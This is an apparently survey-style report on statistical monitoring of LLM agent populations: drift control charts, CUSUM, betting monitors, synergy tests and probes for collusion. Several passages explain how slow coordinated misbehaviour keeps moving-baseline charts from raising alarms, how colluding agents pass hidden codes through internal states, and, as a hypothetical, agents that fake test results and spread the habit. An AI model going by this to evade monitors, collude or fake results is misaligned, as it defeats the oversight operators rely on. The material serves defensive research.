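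A program converts each answer into an embedding and averages the 25 repeats, so that every agent has one table of numbers per date. It then places agents with similar tables close together on a map. The program uses a permutation test to check whether an agent has moved further than chance would explain. It pools the agent's answers from both dates, splits them at random into two groups and measures the distance between the groups. It repeats this many times and counts how often the random distance is at least as large as the real one.

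A second test applies to a whole group. It repeatedly swaps the two dates for a random half or so of the agents and checks whether the group's real movement is unusual compared with the swapped versions. This takes much less computation because the program doesn't recalculate the map each time.

The largest changes in the public health answers came in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pattern was weaker for general politics, where it could have been due to chance, and absent for candy and chocolate. Bridgeford and Helm needed the candy questions to rule out other explanations, such as a general change in how politicians write tweets.

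However, the agents' answers about candy also changed, though without any connection to the pandemic. Some of the apparent change is error, since in simulations the test for single agents flagged 5–10% of unchanged agents when it should have flagged 5%. The rest is presumably real, because new tweets alter the answers slightly and 2,500 answers per date are enough to detect very small differences. The test would therefore raise an alarm almost every time in a population that learns, so an operator needs to know whether the agents have changed more than usual.

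### Reducing a population to one curve

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, turned the comparison of two dates into continuous monitoring. They start with the same tables of average embeddings and calculate the distance between every pair of tables, including tables from different agents and different times:

D = (1/M) · ‖X(n, t) − X(n′, t′)‖

Here M is the number of questions, X(n, t) is the table for agent n at time t, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two tables.

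Five agents checked 1,000 times would have 5,000 tables and about 12.5 million distances, so the next step is to simplify them. Multidimensional scaling does this in much the same way as someone might reconstruct a map from a list of distances between towns. It gives each agent at each time a position ψ, chosen to make

Σ (‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ − Dᵢⱼ)²

as small as possible, where i and j run over all the tables.

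At any one time, the agents' positions form a cloud. Helm and colleagues measure how much the clouds differ between each pair of times, then apply a similar reduction to these differences, which gives one point for the whole population at each time. In their experiments, that point is a single number φ(t), so the population's history becomes a curve. When the curve returns to an earlier value, the population is answering roughly as it did then. Whether the curve rises or falls has no meaning in itself, because the calculation could equally have produced the mirror image.

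The final step is a control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. The chart raises an alarm when

φ(t) < μ − kσ or φ(t) > μ + kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the curve in a reference window. If readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, k = 3 gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings. A smaller k catches smaller changes but raises more false alarms.

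The operator also has to choose the reference window. A fixed baseline always uses the same period near the start, while a moving baseline uses the most recent w readings, so its control limits shift as the readings change.

### Learning, sudden misbehaviour and slow misbehaviour

Helm and colleagues tested both baselines on five agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent began with the answers to ten of 50 questions. Forty of the answers never changed, while the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at each step. When an answer changed, only the agent that had started with the answer to that question received the new one directly, and the others had to ask for it. At each step, every agent put five questions to another agent and could save the replies.

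Agents that kept their old answers were soon right only about 20% of the time on the changing questions. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better, but their answers never stabilised, and so neither did the population's curve, which means that drift in this population is a sign that the agents are working properly.

The curve drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated false alarms when the baseline was fixed at steps 100 to 300, but it stayed mostly within the limits with a moving baseline of 200 steps.

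Helm and colleagues then had one of the five agents misbehave from step 400 by answering with a planted phrase, eventually 75% of the time. When the agent reached that rate within ten steps, the chart with the moving baseline raised several alarms in a row. When the increase took hundreds of steps, the limits moved with the curve and the chart mostly raised no alarms. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden change but settled at a lower level after the gradual one.

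These results come from individual runs with the language model. To measure how often the chart raises an alarm, Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations each of normal behaviour, fast misbehaviour and slow misbehaviour. To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple program that looks up stored answers. When the program finds the planted phrase, it repeats the phrase 80% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o mini did. Fast misbehaviour caused a clear burst of alarms at k = 2, 3 and 5. Slow misbehaviour caused fewer alarms, and at k = 5 it was almost indistinguishable from normal behaviour.

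They used the same stand-in for populations of 100 to 100,000 agents. In one set of runs, 100 misbehaving agents in a population of 100,000 got the planted phrase into the memories of 57% of the others. Each agent had about 1,000 contacts, and the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without misbehaviour. The 57% probably overstates the damage, because an agent counted as affected if its memory held the phrase at all. These runs covered 500 questions, so an affected agent could hold one false answer and still get the rest right.

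With only 50 questions, a single misbehaving agent reached every other agent, whatever the size of the population. In populations of 1,000 or more, alarms then became 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent. Helm and colleagues could see that increase across thousands of checks in 30 pairs of runs, but an operator watching one population would probably miss it.

The large runs are good evidence about the chart but weaker evidence about how far bad answers would spread among real agents, because a language model might reject an odd answer that the stand-in would store and repeat.

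### How a jump becomes normal

A moving baseline can even lose track of a sudden change. Suppose that the reference window holds 200 readings, that k = 3, and that the population's curve jumps by 4 standard deviations and stays there. The first reading after the jump is far outside the limits. But it then enters the window, where it raises both the mean and the standard deviation, and so do the readings after it. When a share p of the window comes from after the jump, a typical new reading lies

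z = 4(1 − p) / √(1 + 16p(1 − p))

of the window's own standard deviations above its mean.

| Readings in the window from after the jump | Mean | Standard deviation | z of a typical reading | Alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 3.42 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.16 | 1.27 | 3.02 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.18 | 1.30 | 2.94 | No |
| 50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | No |
| 200 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 | No |

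A typical reading stops raising alarms after about eight steps, although by then only 4% of the window comes from after the jump. This happens mainly because the standard deviation grows. An approximation in Helm and colleagues' appendix treats the standard deviation as constant, which would give 50 steps instead of eight.

A bigger jump doesn't help much, because it also increases the standard deviation. With these settings, no jump keeps a typical reading outside the limits for more than about 20 steps. The chart is less sensitive to new problems while the jump passes through the window. Helm and colleagues prove that once the window contains only readings from after the jump, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate.

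An alarm should stay on until a person clears it, because an operator who sees the alarms stop could easily conclude that the problem has gone away. The readings that caused the alarm should stay out of the reference window until somebody has explained them. These rules help with sudden jumps, but not with a change that never raises an alarm.

### A trade-off between tolerating learning and catching slow change

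Helm and colleagues prove that this weakness of moving baselines is general. If enough agents misbehave together, they can shift the population's curve by any amount up to a certain ceiling while keeping the chance of an alarm arbitrarily close to the false alarm rate. The chart compares each reading only with the recent past, so changes too small to stand out within one window can add up over many windows.

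A fixed baseline doesn't adjust to new readings, so a slow change eventually crosses its limits if it moves the curve far enough. But if legitimate learning shifts the curve by more than k standard deviations and the shift lasts, more than half of the later readings will be outside the limits too.

The operator therefore has to choose between a monitor that tolerates learning and one that catches slow misbehaviour. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can do both against every adversary, but they have not proved this or specified the technical conditions the conjecture would need.

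The proof for moving baselines makes several assumptions:

- Normal readings are independent and all follow the same distribution.
- Extreme readings are rare.
- The expected shift in the curve is proportional to the number of bad answers, up to a limit, however thinly the misbehaving agents spread them over time.
- The shift becomes more predictable as more agents misbehave.
- The less often agents misbehave, the less the curve moves at each step.

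Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption fails even in their simulation, where the healthy curve drifts. They expect the result to hold under a weaker version of the assumption.

The assumption about proportional shifts seems more important. It holds only if bad answers have a lasting effect, but agents that favour recent memories may forget or replace them. A campaign slow enough to go unnoticed might then be too slow to have much effect. The simulations by Helm and colleagues do show gradual misbehaviour succeeding against such agents, but only at the speeds tested. How long agents remember bad answers may therefore matter as much for security as the choice of chart.

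The conjecture is most convincing for monitors that measure only how much the answers have changed. If five agents start giving a new answer to a question about the weather, the curve moves in the same way whether the weather has changed or someone has misled them. A monitor with accurate weather data can distinguish the two cases. In the simulation, the agents' accuracy fell during the slow misbehaviour, which anyone with the correct answers could have seen.

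*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses this kind of outside information to track prediction models. The paper's example is a hospital model that uses a patient's age to predict the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the monitor adjusts its baseline, because the model has already learned from many young patients. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the predictions go wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.

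This doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers all adversaries, and the method requires data on patients' outcomes. But it suggests that some monitors can tolerate one kind of change while catching another, if they can check results against real outcomes. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain when monitors also have access to reasoning traces, tool calls and memory, but they call this an open question.

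### Adding up small deviations

An operator can catch smaller changes by adding up deviations instead of judging each reading separately. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed this method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. For upward changes, it is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − a)

where z(t) is the distance of the new reading above the baseline mean in standard deviations, and a is an allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. A second sum does the same for downward changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common allowance and four as a common alarm threshold.

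Suppose the curve rises by one standard deviation and stays there. A control chart with k = 3 and a fixed baseline takes about 44 readings on average to raise an alarm, because only 2.3% of the new readings exceed the upper limit. The cumulative sum grows by an average of 0.5 per reading and reaches its threshold after about eight readings. At these settings it also raises more false alarms, about one every 170 readings instead of one every 370.

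Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used cumulative sums to monitor single agents while they worked. A small neural network learns from healthy runs to predict the record of an agent's next step, and the method adds up the prediction errors. Dubey compared this with a detector that judges each step separately, using about 1,000 runs with planted faults. The cumulative method caught 9 percentage points more of the faults when a run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points more when at least nine steps remained. Accumulation is most useful when a problem has time to develop, as slow drift does.

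However, a cumulative sum also needs a baseline, so it has the same trade-off. Helm and colleagues point out that with a moving baseline, a lasting change stops adding to the sum once it fills the reference window. If the baseline is fixed, the sum also accumulates legitimate learning and flags it sooner than an ordinary chart would. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports an extreme case from agents that use a learned model of their environment instead of a language model. The signal wandered even when nothing was wrong, and the cumulative sum had a false positive rate of more than 95%.

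Helm and colleagues suggest running an ordinary control chart and a cumulative-sum chart on the same curve, because one may detect misbehaviour that the other misses. They haven't tested the combination, and every additional chart adds false alarms.

### Keeping a reference that does not move

Another remedy is to freeze a record of how the agents behaved when the operator approved them. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues that checking each action against fixed rules can't replace such a record, because an agent can change its habits without breaking a rule. In one of Fernandez's simulations, the share of an agent's actions that used low-risk tools fell from 72% to 26% as it turned to tools for writing and sending. The rule checker found no violations because every action was allowed.

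A monitor that compared the agents' mix of actions with the frozen record detected the drift in all of Fernandez's tests, 9 to 258 steps after it began. The tests were small and the agents followed scripts. Every test used drift that the monitor should catch, so the results don't show how often it would also flag useful learning.

A frozen record also goes out of date when the operator changes the model. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents running Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to agents running Llama 3.1 8B on the same tasks. The monitor did little better than chance at separating failed runs from healthy ones and raised a false alarm on 75% of the healthy runs. It worked well after recalibration on healthy Llama runs.

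*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that after a real change, operators may need to suspend and rebuild the old calibration. But if the operator rebuilds the reference from the running population, it will include any bad habits the agents have developed since launch. It is safer to run the new model in a separate copy of the population, restored from memories that someone has checked, and take the new reference from that copy.

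The operator can also chart questions with permanent answers separately from those whose answers change. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers. A chart for those 40 could use a fixed baseline without flagging agents for keeping up with events, much as the candy questions gave Bridgeford and Helm a control. The other ten would need a moving baseline, ideally with regular checks against the true answers. Slow changes in the agents' answers to those ten would still be hard to detect where nobody knows the truth. Helm and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

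A frozen reference doesn't mean that the monitor has to decide in advance what to look for. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a method that keeps a fixed set of normal examples but keeps changing its guess about what is different. Before each new output arrives, a program picks a feature that it expects to be more common than in the normal examples, such as vague answers, and bets imaginary money on it. The running total is

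M(t) = [1 + M(t − 1)] · [1 + λ(t) · r(t)]

where λ is the size of the bet and r is how much more strongly the new output shows the feature than the normal examples do on average. The 1 added to M(t − 1) is a fresh stake at every step, because a change could begin at any time.

If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average and the total grows only by the fresh stakes. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, a false alarm then takes at least 1,000 checks on average, provided there are enough normal examples. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 30 examples were enough to keep false alarms under control. If the total is 100 when behaviour changes and each bet then gains 20%, the total passes 1,000 after 13 checks.

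In tests on three real collections of text or images, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the method detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed guess. When a language model proposes the features, the alarm also includes a description of what seems to have changed. But the method assumes that outputs are independent, which will often be false for agents that talk to each other. It also treats any lasting difference from the normal examples as a change, so it would eventually flag useful learning as well.

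### Running the chart live

The published version of Helm and colleagues' method isn't ready for live monitoring because, like EAMI, it works on a completed record. It calculates the map and the curve from all the data at once, so the value at step 410 partly depends on the agents' answers at step 900. Its lead time in live use is therefore unknown.

Helm and colleagues describe two ways to adapt it. The operator can build the map from a reference period, then add new readings without moving the old ones. For large populations, the operator can instead recalculate the map over limited stretches of time and align each version with a fixed reference. Either way, an agent that was already misbehaving during the reference period would influence the map later used to judge it. The operator should therefore choose a period that someone has checked by other means, such as reading a sample of logs.

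A population that has just started may have no past period from which to take a baseline. Some cumulative sums are "self-starting": they begin after as few as three readings and update the mean and standard deviation with every new one. According to *CUSUM ARL* (2019), they need fresh warm-up readings after every restart. Like any method that takes its baseline from the population's own behaviour, they can't reveal misbehaviour that was there from the start.

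Live use also requires permission to question the agents, which an outsider watching Moltbook doesn't have. The operator should keep the test questions out of the agents' memories, since remembering them might change the behaviour the test measures. The agents' answers may differ from what they do at work, so the operator should also chart quantities from the logs, such as the daily number of agents using each tool.

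An alarm on the population's curve doesn't identify the agents behind it. Helm and colleagues suggest charting each agent's position on the map, which might find a misbehaving agent more directly. But a hundred agents would need a hundred charts, each with its own false alarms, and a moving baseline would still have difficulty detecting slow change on each chart.

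## Testing whether agents are acting together

A control chart can show that a population has changed, but not whether its agents are acting together. In the paper market described earlier, four selling agents began updating their prices at nine o'clock. They may have been reacting to the same input, such as a supplier that started publishing its costs at nine. They may have been cooperating openly, after one agent suggested in the shared notes that simultaneous updates would confuse customers less. Or they may have been colluding, using the simultaneous updates to check that none of them was undercutting the others.

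The price changes look the same in all three cases, but an experiment can partly distinguish them. The marketplace could delay sending the supplier's costs to two of the agents by an hour. If those two then start updating their prices an hour later, they were reacting to the costs. Where experiments are impractical, statistical tests can help to distinguish interaction from a common cause. These tests can't distinguish cooperation from collusion, because that difference depends on what the agents are trying to achieve and at whose expense.

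### Information that only the group carries

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a test for coordination that needs only a record of what each agent did and when. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the share of observations in which X has the value x and Y has the value y. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If X is what the agents do now and Y is what happens next, the formula measures how well X predicts Y.

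Suppose two selling agents, A and B, post prices that end in an odd or an even number of cents, at random and independently. An hour later, both raise their prices if exactly one of the two endings was odd, and otherwise they change nothing. Logicians call this rule an "exclusive or". Someone who knows only A's ending still faces even odds of a price rise. Each of the four combinations of A's ending and the outcome has a probability of ¼, so

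I(A; Y) = 4 · ¼ · log₂ [¼ / (½ · ½)] = 0 bits

The same is true of B. But someone who knows both endings can predict the outcome with certainty:

I(A, B; Y) = 4 · ¼ · log₂ [¼ / (¼ · ½)] = 1 bit

The whole bit of information is synergy, which the agents carry jointly and neither carries alone. Studying only one agent's price endings would never reveal the rule.

In general, as Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain, the information that two agents carry has four parts:

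I(A, B; Y) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

Redundancy is information that either agent provides on its own. If both agents copy the same price list, and the list determines what they do next, then observing either one is enough to predict what both will do, so all of the information is redundant. Agents that react to the same input therefore tend to produce redundancy rather than synergy.

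Most real cases lie in between, and the amount of synergy then depends on how the analyst measures redundancy. If A and B raise their prices only when both endings are odd, the two endings together provide 0.81 bits of information about the outcome, and each alone provides 0.31. A common rule sets redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also work through a stricter measure of synergy, which counts only what someone could learn about the outcome without learning anything about either ending. For the same log, this measure gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

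### Two criteria and two ways to shuffle

A complete decomposition becomes intractable with six or more variables, so Riedl uses two simpler criteria. The practical criterion compares the group with the sum of its members:

S = I(V(t); V(t + 1)) − Σ I(Xₖ(t); V(t + 1))

V describes the whole group, for example its average price, and Xₖ is what agent k does. A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its next state better than the sum of the members' separate contributions. A negative score is inconclusive because the formula can subtract the same information once for every agent. If ten agents all carry the same bit, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, which could hide a lot of synergy elsewhere in their behaviour.

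The emergence capacity criterion measures the synergy between each pair of agents' present states in predicting what both will do next, then takes the median over all pairs. The analyst doesn't have to choose a V, but the criterion misses coordination that only appears among three or more agents.

A positive score on the practical criterion doesn't prove that agents interact, either. Two agents might each have a habit, "high" or "low", that they change rarely and independently of each other. In a long record, the number of agents with the "high" habit gives almost 1.5 bits of information about its own next value, while each agent's habit gives about 0.5 bits about that same value. Subtracting the two agents' combined 1 bit from 1.5 leaves a score of about 0.5 bits, although the agents have never had any contact.

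Riedl therefore compares each score with null models, which are shuffled copies of the real record. If the record is a table with one row per round and one column per agent, there are two ways to shuffle it:

- A row shuffle swaps the agents' actions at random within each round. The group's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role.
- A column shuffle moves actions in time. One version shifts the columns relative to each other, so that each agent keeps its own rhythm but no longer lines up with the others. Another cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks for all agents together.

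If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the result also depends on how the record is shuffled. Shifting the columns of the two agents with habits would leave their score at about 0.5 bits, so the test would correctly find no coordination. Reordering blocks would break up the habits and lower the shuffled scores, which could make the real record look coordinated.

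### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl tried the method on a guessing game. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. To succeed, some agents have to adjust while others hold back.

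Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules and advice on strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who lives in Berlin. The third included personas and told each agent to think about what other agents might guess. Groups had similar success rates under all three prompts but coordinated differently.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona, thinking about others |
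| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero (p-value) | below 10⁻¹⁵ | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's next error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | below 10⁻¹³ |

Riedl could reliably use agents' behaviour to predict how far their group would next miss the target only when the agents thought about each other. A third agent added almost no information beyond what the best pair provided. Riedl concludes that the agents that thought about each other had taken on complementary roles while staying aligned on the shared goal.

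The pooled evidence for synergy is strong, but an operator usually has only one population to test. On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. With emergence capacity, 32% of groups did, but an operator relying on it would still have missed two groups out of three.

The feedback is also a common input, since all ten agents receive it at the same time. To account for this, Riedl simulated agents that follow the feedback mechanically and measured how far the real agents departed from them. In a check that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only the groups that thought about others showed emergence capacity beyond this baseline (p = 0.025). With a simpler correction for time trends, only the other two kinds of group passed. Riedl considers the simulated baseline the stricter test, which seems right,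 but an operator should choose the baseline before looking at the results.

### How much data the estimate needs

Short records make mutual information look larger than it is, because some combinations turn up together by chance. A standard approximation for the excess is

excess ≈ (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where a and b are the numbers of values that X and Y can take and N is the number of observations. Two agents that can each be "high" or "low" have four possible joint states now and four in the next round, so the excess is about 6.5/N. With 20 observations, two unconnected agents would seem to carry about 0.3 bits about their own future. Getting the excess down to 0.01 bits takes about 650 observations, or 27 days of hourly records. With three levels per agent it takes about 4,600.

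Analysts can subtract an estimate of the excess, as Riedl does, but the remaining error is large when records are short. Riedl and Rosas point out that errors also compound, because synergy is calculated by subtracting one large estimate from another. If the agents learn, their behaviour may well have changed before the record is long enough.

### A test that could only give one answer

Shuffling can also go wrong through a simple programming mistake. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the logs of a small German wiki that thousands of agents had used as a message board. The test counted pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within 24 hours, and compared this with the count after shuffling the agents' names.

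In the first attempt, all 2,286,667 pairs consisted of edits by different agents, with a p-value of 0.0005. The perfect match made Murtuza suspicious. The program had discarded every pair of edits made by a single agent before the test, so it would have found "coordination" in any data.

In the corrected test, different agents had made the edits in 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%). This was significantly fewer than in the shuffled data, because agents often edited the same page several times in a row. The result was evidence against coordination, yet the agents were coordinating in writing: about 32% of all edits contained the kind of language they used to pass on messages, such as "relay". The test measured only timing, and Murtuza warns that it had limited power with 606 agents.

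### Agents that are alike because they share a model

A shared model can make agents behave alike even when they have no contact. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, each with three different prompts, bid in simulated auctions. They predicted each agent's bids from the features of the orders on sale, then checked whether the prediction errors were correlated across agents. The correlation was 0.053 between agents on the same model and 0.0001 between agents on different models. It fell when the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

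This kind of similarity can cost a seller money. If two bidders choose bids independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3. If they always choose the same bid, it averages 1/2, although each bidder's own bids are spread exactly as before. Tests that examine one bidder at a time therefore can't detect the difference, however much data they use.

Honest bidders' bids can be correlated, which makes it hard to detect coordination by comparing pairs of bidders. Xu and colleagues tested this on 77,684 bids from automated auctions on the Ethereum blockchain. After they removed pairs belonging to the same operator, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate could still flag only correlations above 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered the threshold to 0.50, about nine times the average correlation from sharing a model. More data would not help,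 because the correlations between these presumably honest bidders are not sampling noise.

The Ethereum bidders weren't language models, so the thresholds may not apply to agents. But agents built on a few popular models will probably also resemble each other for innocent reasons. Xu and colleagues suggest counting independent decision-makers instead of proving a conspiracy. When they grouped 40 bidding identities under 23 operators, a standard index of market concentration rose from 0.066 to 0.228. The same count is possible for agents if the logs record each agent's model and owner.

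### Coordination isn't harm

Synergy shows that the agents' actions fit together, but not what purpose they serve, so a good team and a cartel could get the same score. In Riedl's game, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better.

Collusion can also produce no synergy. If four agents keep their price at $14, nothing varies and the mutual information is zero. If three of them instead copy every price change the fourth makes, the information they carry is mostly redundant. A synergy test would miss both arrangements, so operators worried about collusion need methods that test for it directly.

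### Monitoring internal states

Monitors that read everything agents write, including their reasoning, still miss some collusion, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents. Some researchers therefore monitor the activations inside the models.

Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, studied agents that send each other internal states directly instead of text. This is faster than writing messages, but it leaves nothing for a person to read. In their simulated auctions, members of a cartel used such a state as a code for keeping bids low. The monitor applies three checks in order:

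1. It measures how unusual the transmitted state is compared with normal communication.
2. It compares the receiver's bids with those in a matching case without the suspect state.
3. It breaks the state down into simpler features, which can help a person to interpret the alarm.

The monitor achieved an average AUROC of 0.993 when both agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen case of collusion a higher score than a randomly chosen honest case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so a high value doesn't guarantee a low false alarm rate at a useful threshold.

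Kaur and colleagues fitted the monitor to normal communication only, which is an advantage because nobody has examples of future codes. But the attack was artificial, because they optimised one fixed code in advance and instructed the receiver to interpret a private signal. The AUROC also covers detection of collusion in plain text, not just in code.

The monitor's success seems to come mostly from the comparison with a matching case. In auctions with up to 100 bidders, that check alone separated collusion from non-collusion perfectly, while each of the others scored between 0.5 and 0.67. A company that runs the models itself could repeat a decision without the suspect state, at extra cost, but an outsider could not.

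### Did the agent decide to collude, or only receive the instruction?

Another approach uses a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) scores each agent with a probe and combines the scores across the group. This method achieved AUROCs of up to 1.00 on the paper's benchmark, NARCBench. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue that such results mostly show that the probe can identify which agents were told to collude.

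In their main experiment, three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a "target". In 1,000 discussions, some agents received a secret brief to steer the group towards the target. Another 1,900 discussions involved no collusion, but many of them resembled it:

| Control group | Discussions | What a false alarm would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
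| Agents coordinate privately for an honest reason | 600 | The monitor reacts to private contact or extra instructions |
| Agents receive the collusion brief but refuse | 300 | It reacts to the brief |
| Agents prefer the target and may say so | 150 | It reacts to support for the target |
| The chair openly mentions costs that favour the target | 150 | It reacts to pressure on the group |
| Agents receive no extra instructions | 700 | It reacts to ordinary discussion |

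Mohsin and Rahman identify three pitfalls in earlier evaluations. One is scoring a discussion after the vote, when the outcome reveals the collusion. A rule that flagged any vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but could detect nothing before it.

Another pitfall is comparing colluders only with agents that never received the brief. A probe trained in the NARCBench way could not distinguish colluders from agents that had refused (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's version of a different published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. A probe they trained with refusers among the honest examples reached an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the brief and the private messages from the context and scored the same replies again. The unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop, though a probe trained on agents' own choices fell less, from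 0.93 to 0.73.

The last pitfall is giving probes credit for outperforming text monitors when the text contains little evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Even a classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 86% for the probe. Much of the probe's advantage came from detecting the brief.

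The probe trained on choices comes closest to what an operator needs. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same brief and let each decide whether to join, so the probe could not rely on differences in their instructions. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.91 in the main experiment but caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. It had the most trouble telling collusion from honest cooperation, and was most likely to raise false alarms about honest agents that coordinated in private.

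Probes could still help find an instruction the operator doesn't know about, for example after someone has hacked an agent. They seem less likely to catch agents that begin colluding without an instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their main probe to such cases from another study, it did no better than chance. A simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly.

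### Suspiciously stable prices

Competition regulators can't read the minds of company directors either, so they also look for suspicious patterns in prices and bids. One pattern is a price that hardly changes. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, lists the coefficient of variation among the usual measures:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

The idea has some support from real cartels. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that when a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation rose by more than 200%, making the coefficient of variation more than 3.5 times as large. They then searched petrol prices around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002 for pockets of unusual stability and found none.

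The calculation needs only the agents' prices, so an outsider can do it. It can also catch the fixed $14 price that a synergy test misses. But prices can be stable for innocent reasons. If costs never change, competitive prices may not change much, and an agent with a low temperature setting may keep giving the same answer to the same prompt. A stable price is more suspicious when the sellers' costs have changed a lot over the same period.

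In *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor say that a good screen should have few false alarms, miss few cases, be easy to run and be costly to avoid even for someone who knows about it. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet with software agents, which could add a few random cents to an agreed price at almost no cost. But the random changes would also make it harder for colluders to notice when one of them undercuts the rest.

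Operators with many markets can start by testing small groups of similar agents. In the simulations of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), groups of three patient language-model agents raised prices by 36%, groups of four by 11% and groups of five by 3%. Pairing language-model agents with conventional learning algorithms prevented lasting coordination.

Regulators treat a suspicious pattern as a reason for an audit, not as proof. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends learning from this practice, but warns that the boundary between useful cooperation and collusion is hard to draw. An operator can make the audit easier by writing down in advance what agents may coordinate on. In the paper market, for example, the rule might allow agents to warn each other about late deliveries but not to discuss prices,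 and an auditor could check their messages against it.

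## Measuring the spread of a behaviour and the population's recovery

Agents can influence one another without a bad habit taking over. While the population runs, a monitor can measure how many other agents each affected agent passes a known bad habit to, which shows whether the habit will keep spreading or fade. It can also measure how quickly the population returns to normal after a small disturbance. Even before any bad behaviour has taken hold, slow recovery might be a sign that the population is fragile, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

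### The reproduction number

Before launch, an operator can calculate the reproduction number R (the average number of further agents that one affected agent brings to the same behaviour) from tests on single agents. In a running population where agents meet at a steady rate,

R = contacts per hour × probability of adoption per contact × hours an agent stays affected

Suppose an agent starts faking test results. It shows its work to 3 other agents an hour, each of them copies the behaviour with probability 0.4, and the agent continues for 2 hours before someone resets it. On average, it then leads R = 3 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.4 other agents to fake results. Those agents lead to about 5.8 more, and those to about 13.8.

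If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before and the behaviour dies out. Each faker here has 6 contacts in total, so the probability of adoption would have to fall below 1 in 6. The operator could instead reset affected agents within 50 minutes, or limit them to fewer than 1.25 contacts an hour.

R also falls without any intervention, because more and more contacts are with agents already affected. Once 58% of the population fakes results, only 42% of contacts can produce a new case, so R falls from 2.4 to about 1 (2.4 × 0.42). A falling R can therefore mean that the behaviour has nearly finished spreading.

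The formula assumes that every contact has the same chance of persuading an agent. If agents adopt a behaviour only after several of their contacts have, it can take over with an R below 1 when enough agents start with it, as in Baumann and Starnini's simulations. A monitor should therefore track the number of affected agents as well as R.

### How readily agents copy a cheat

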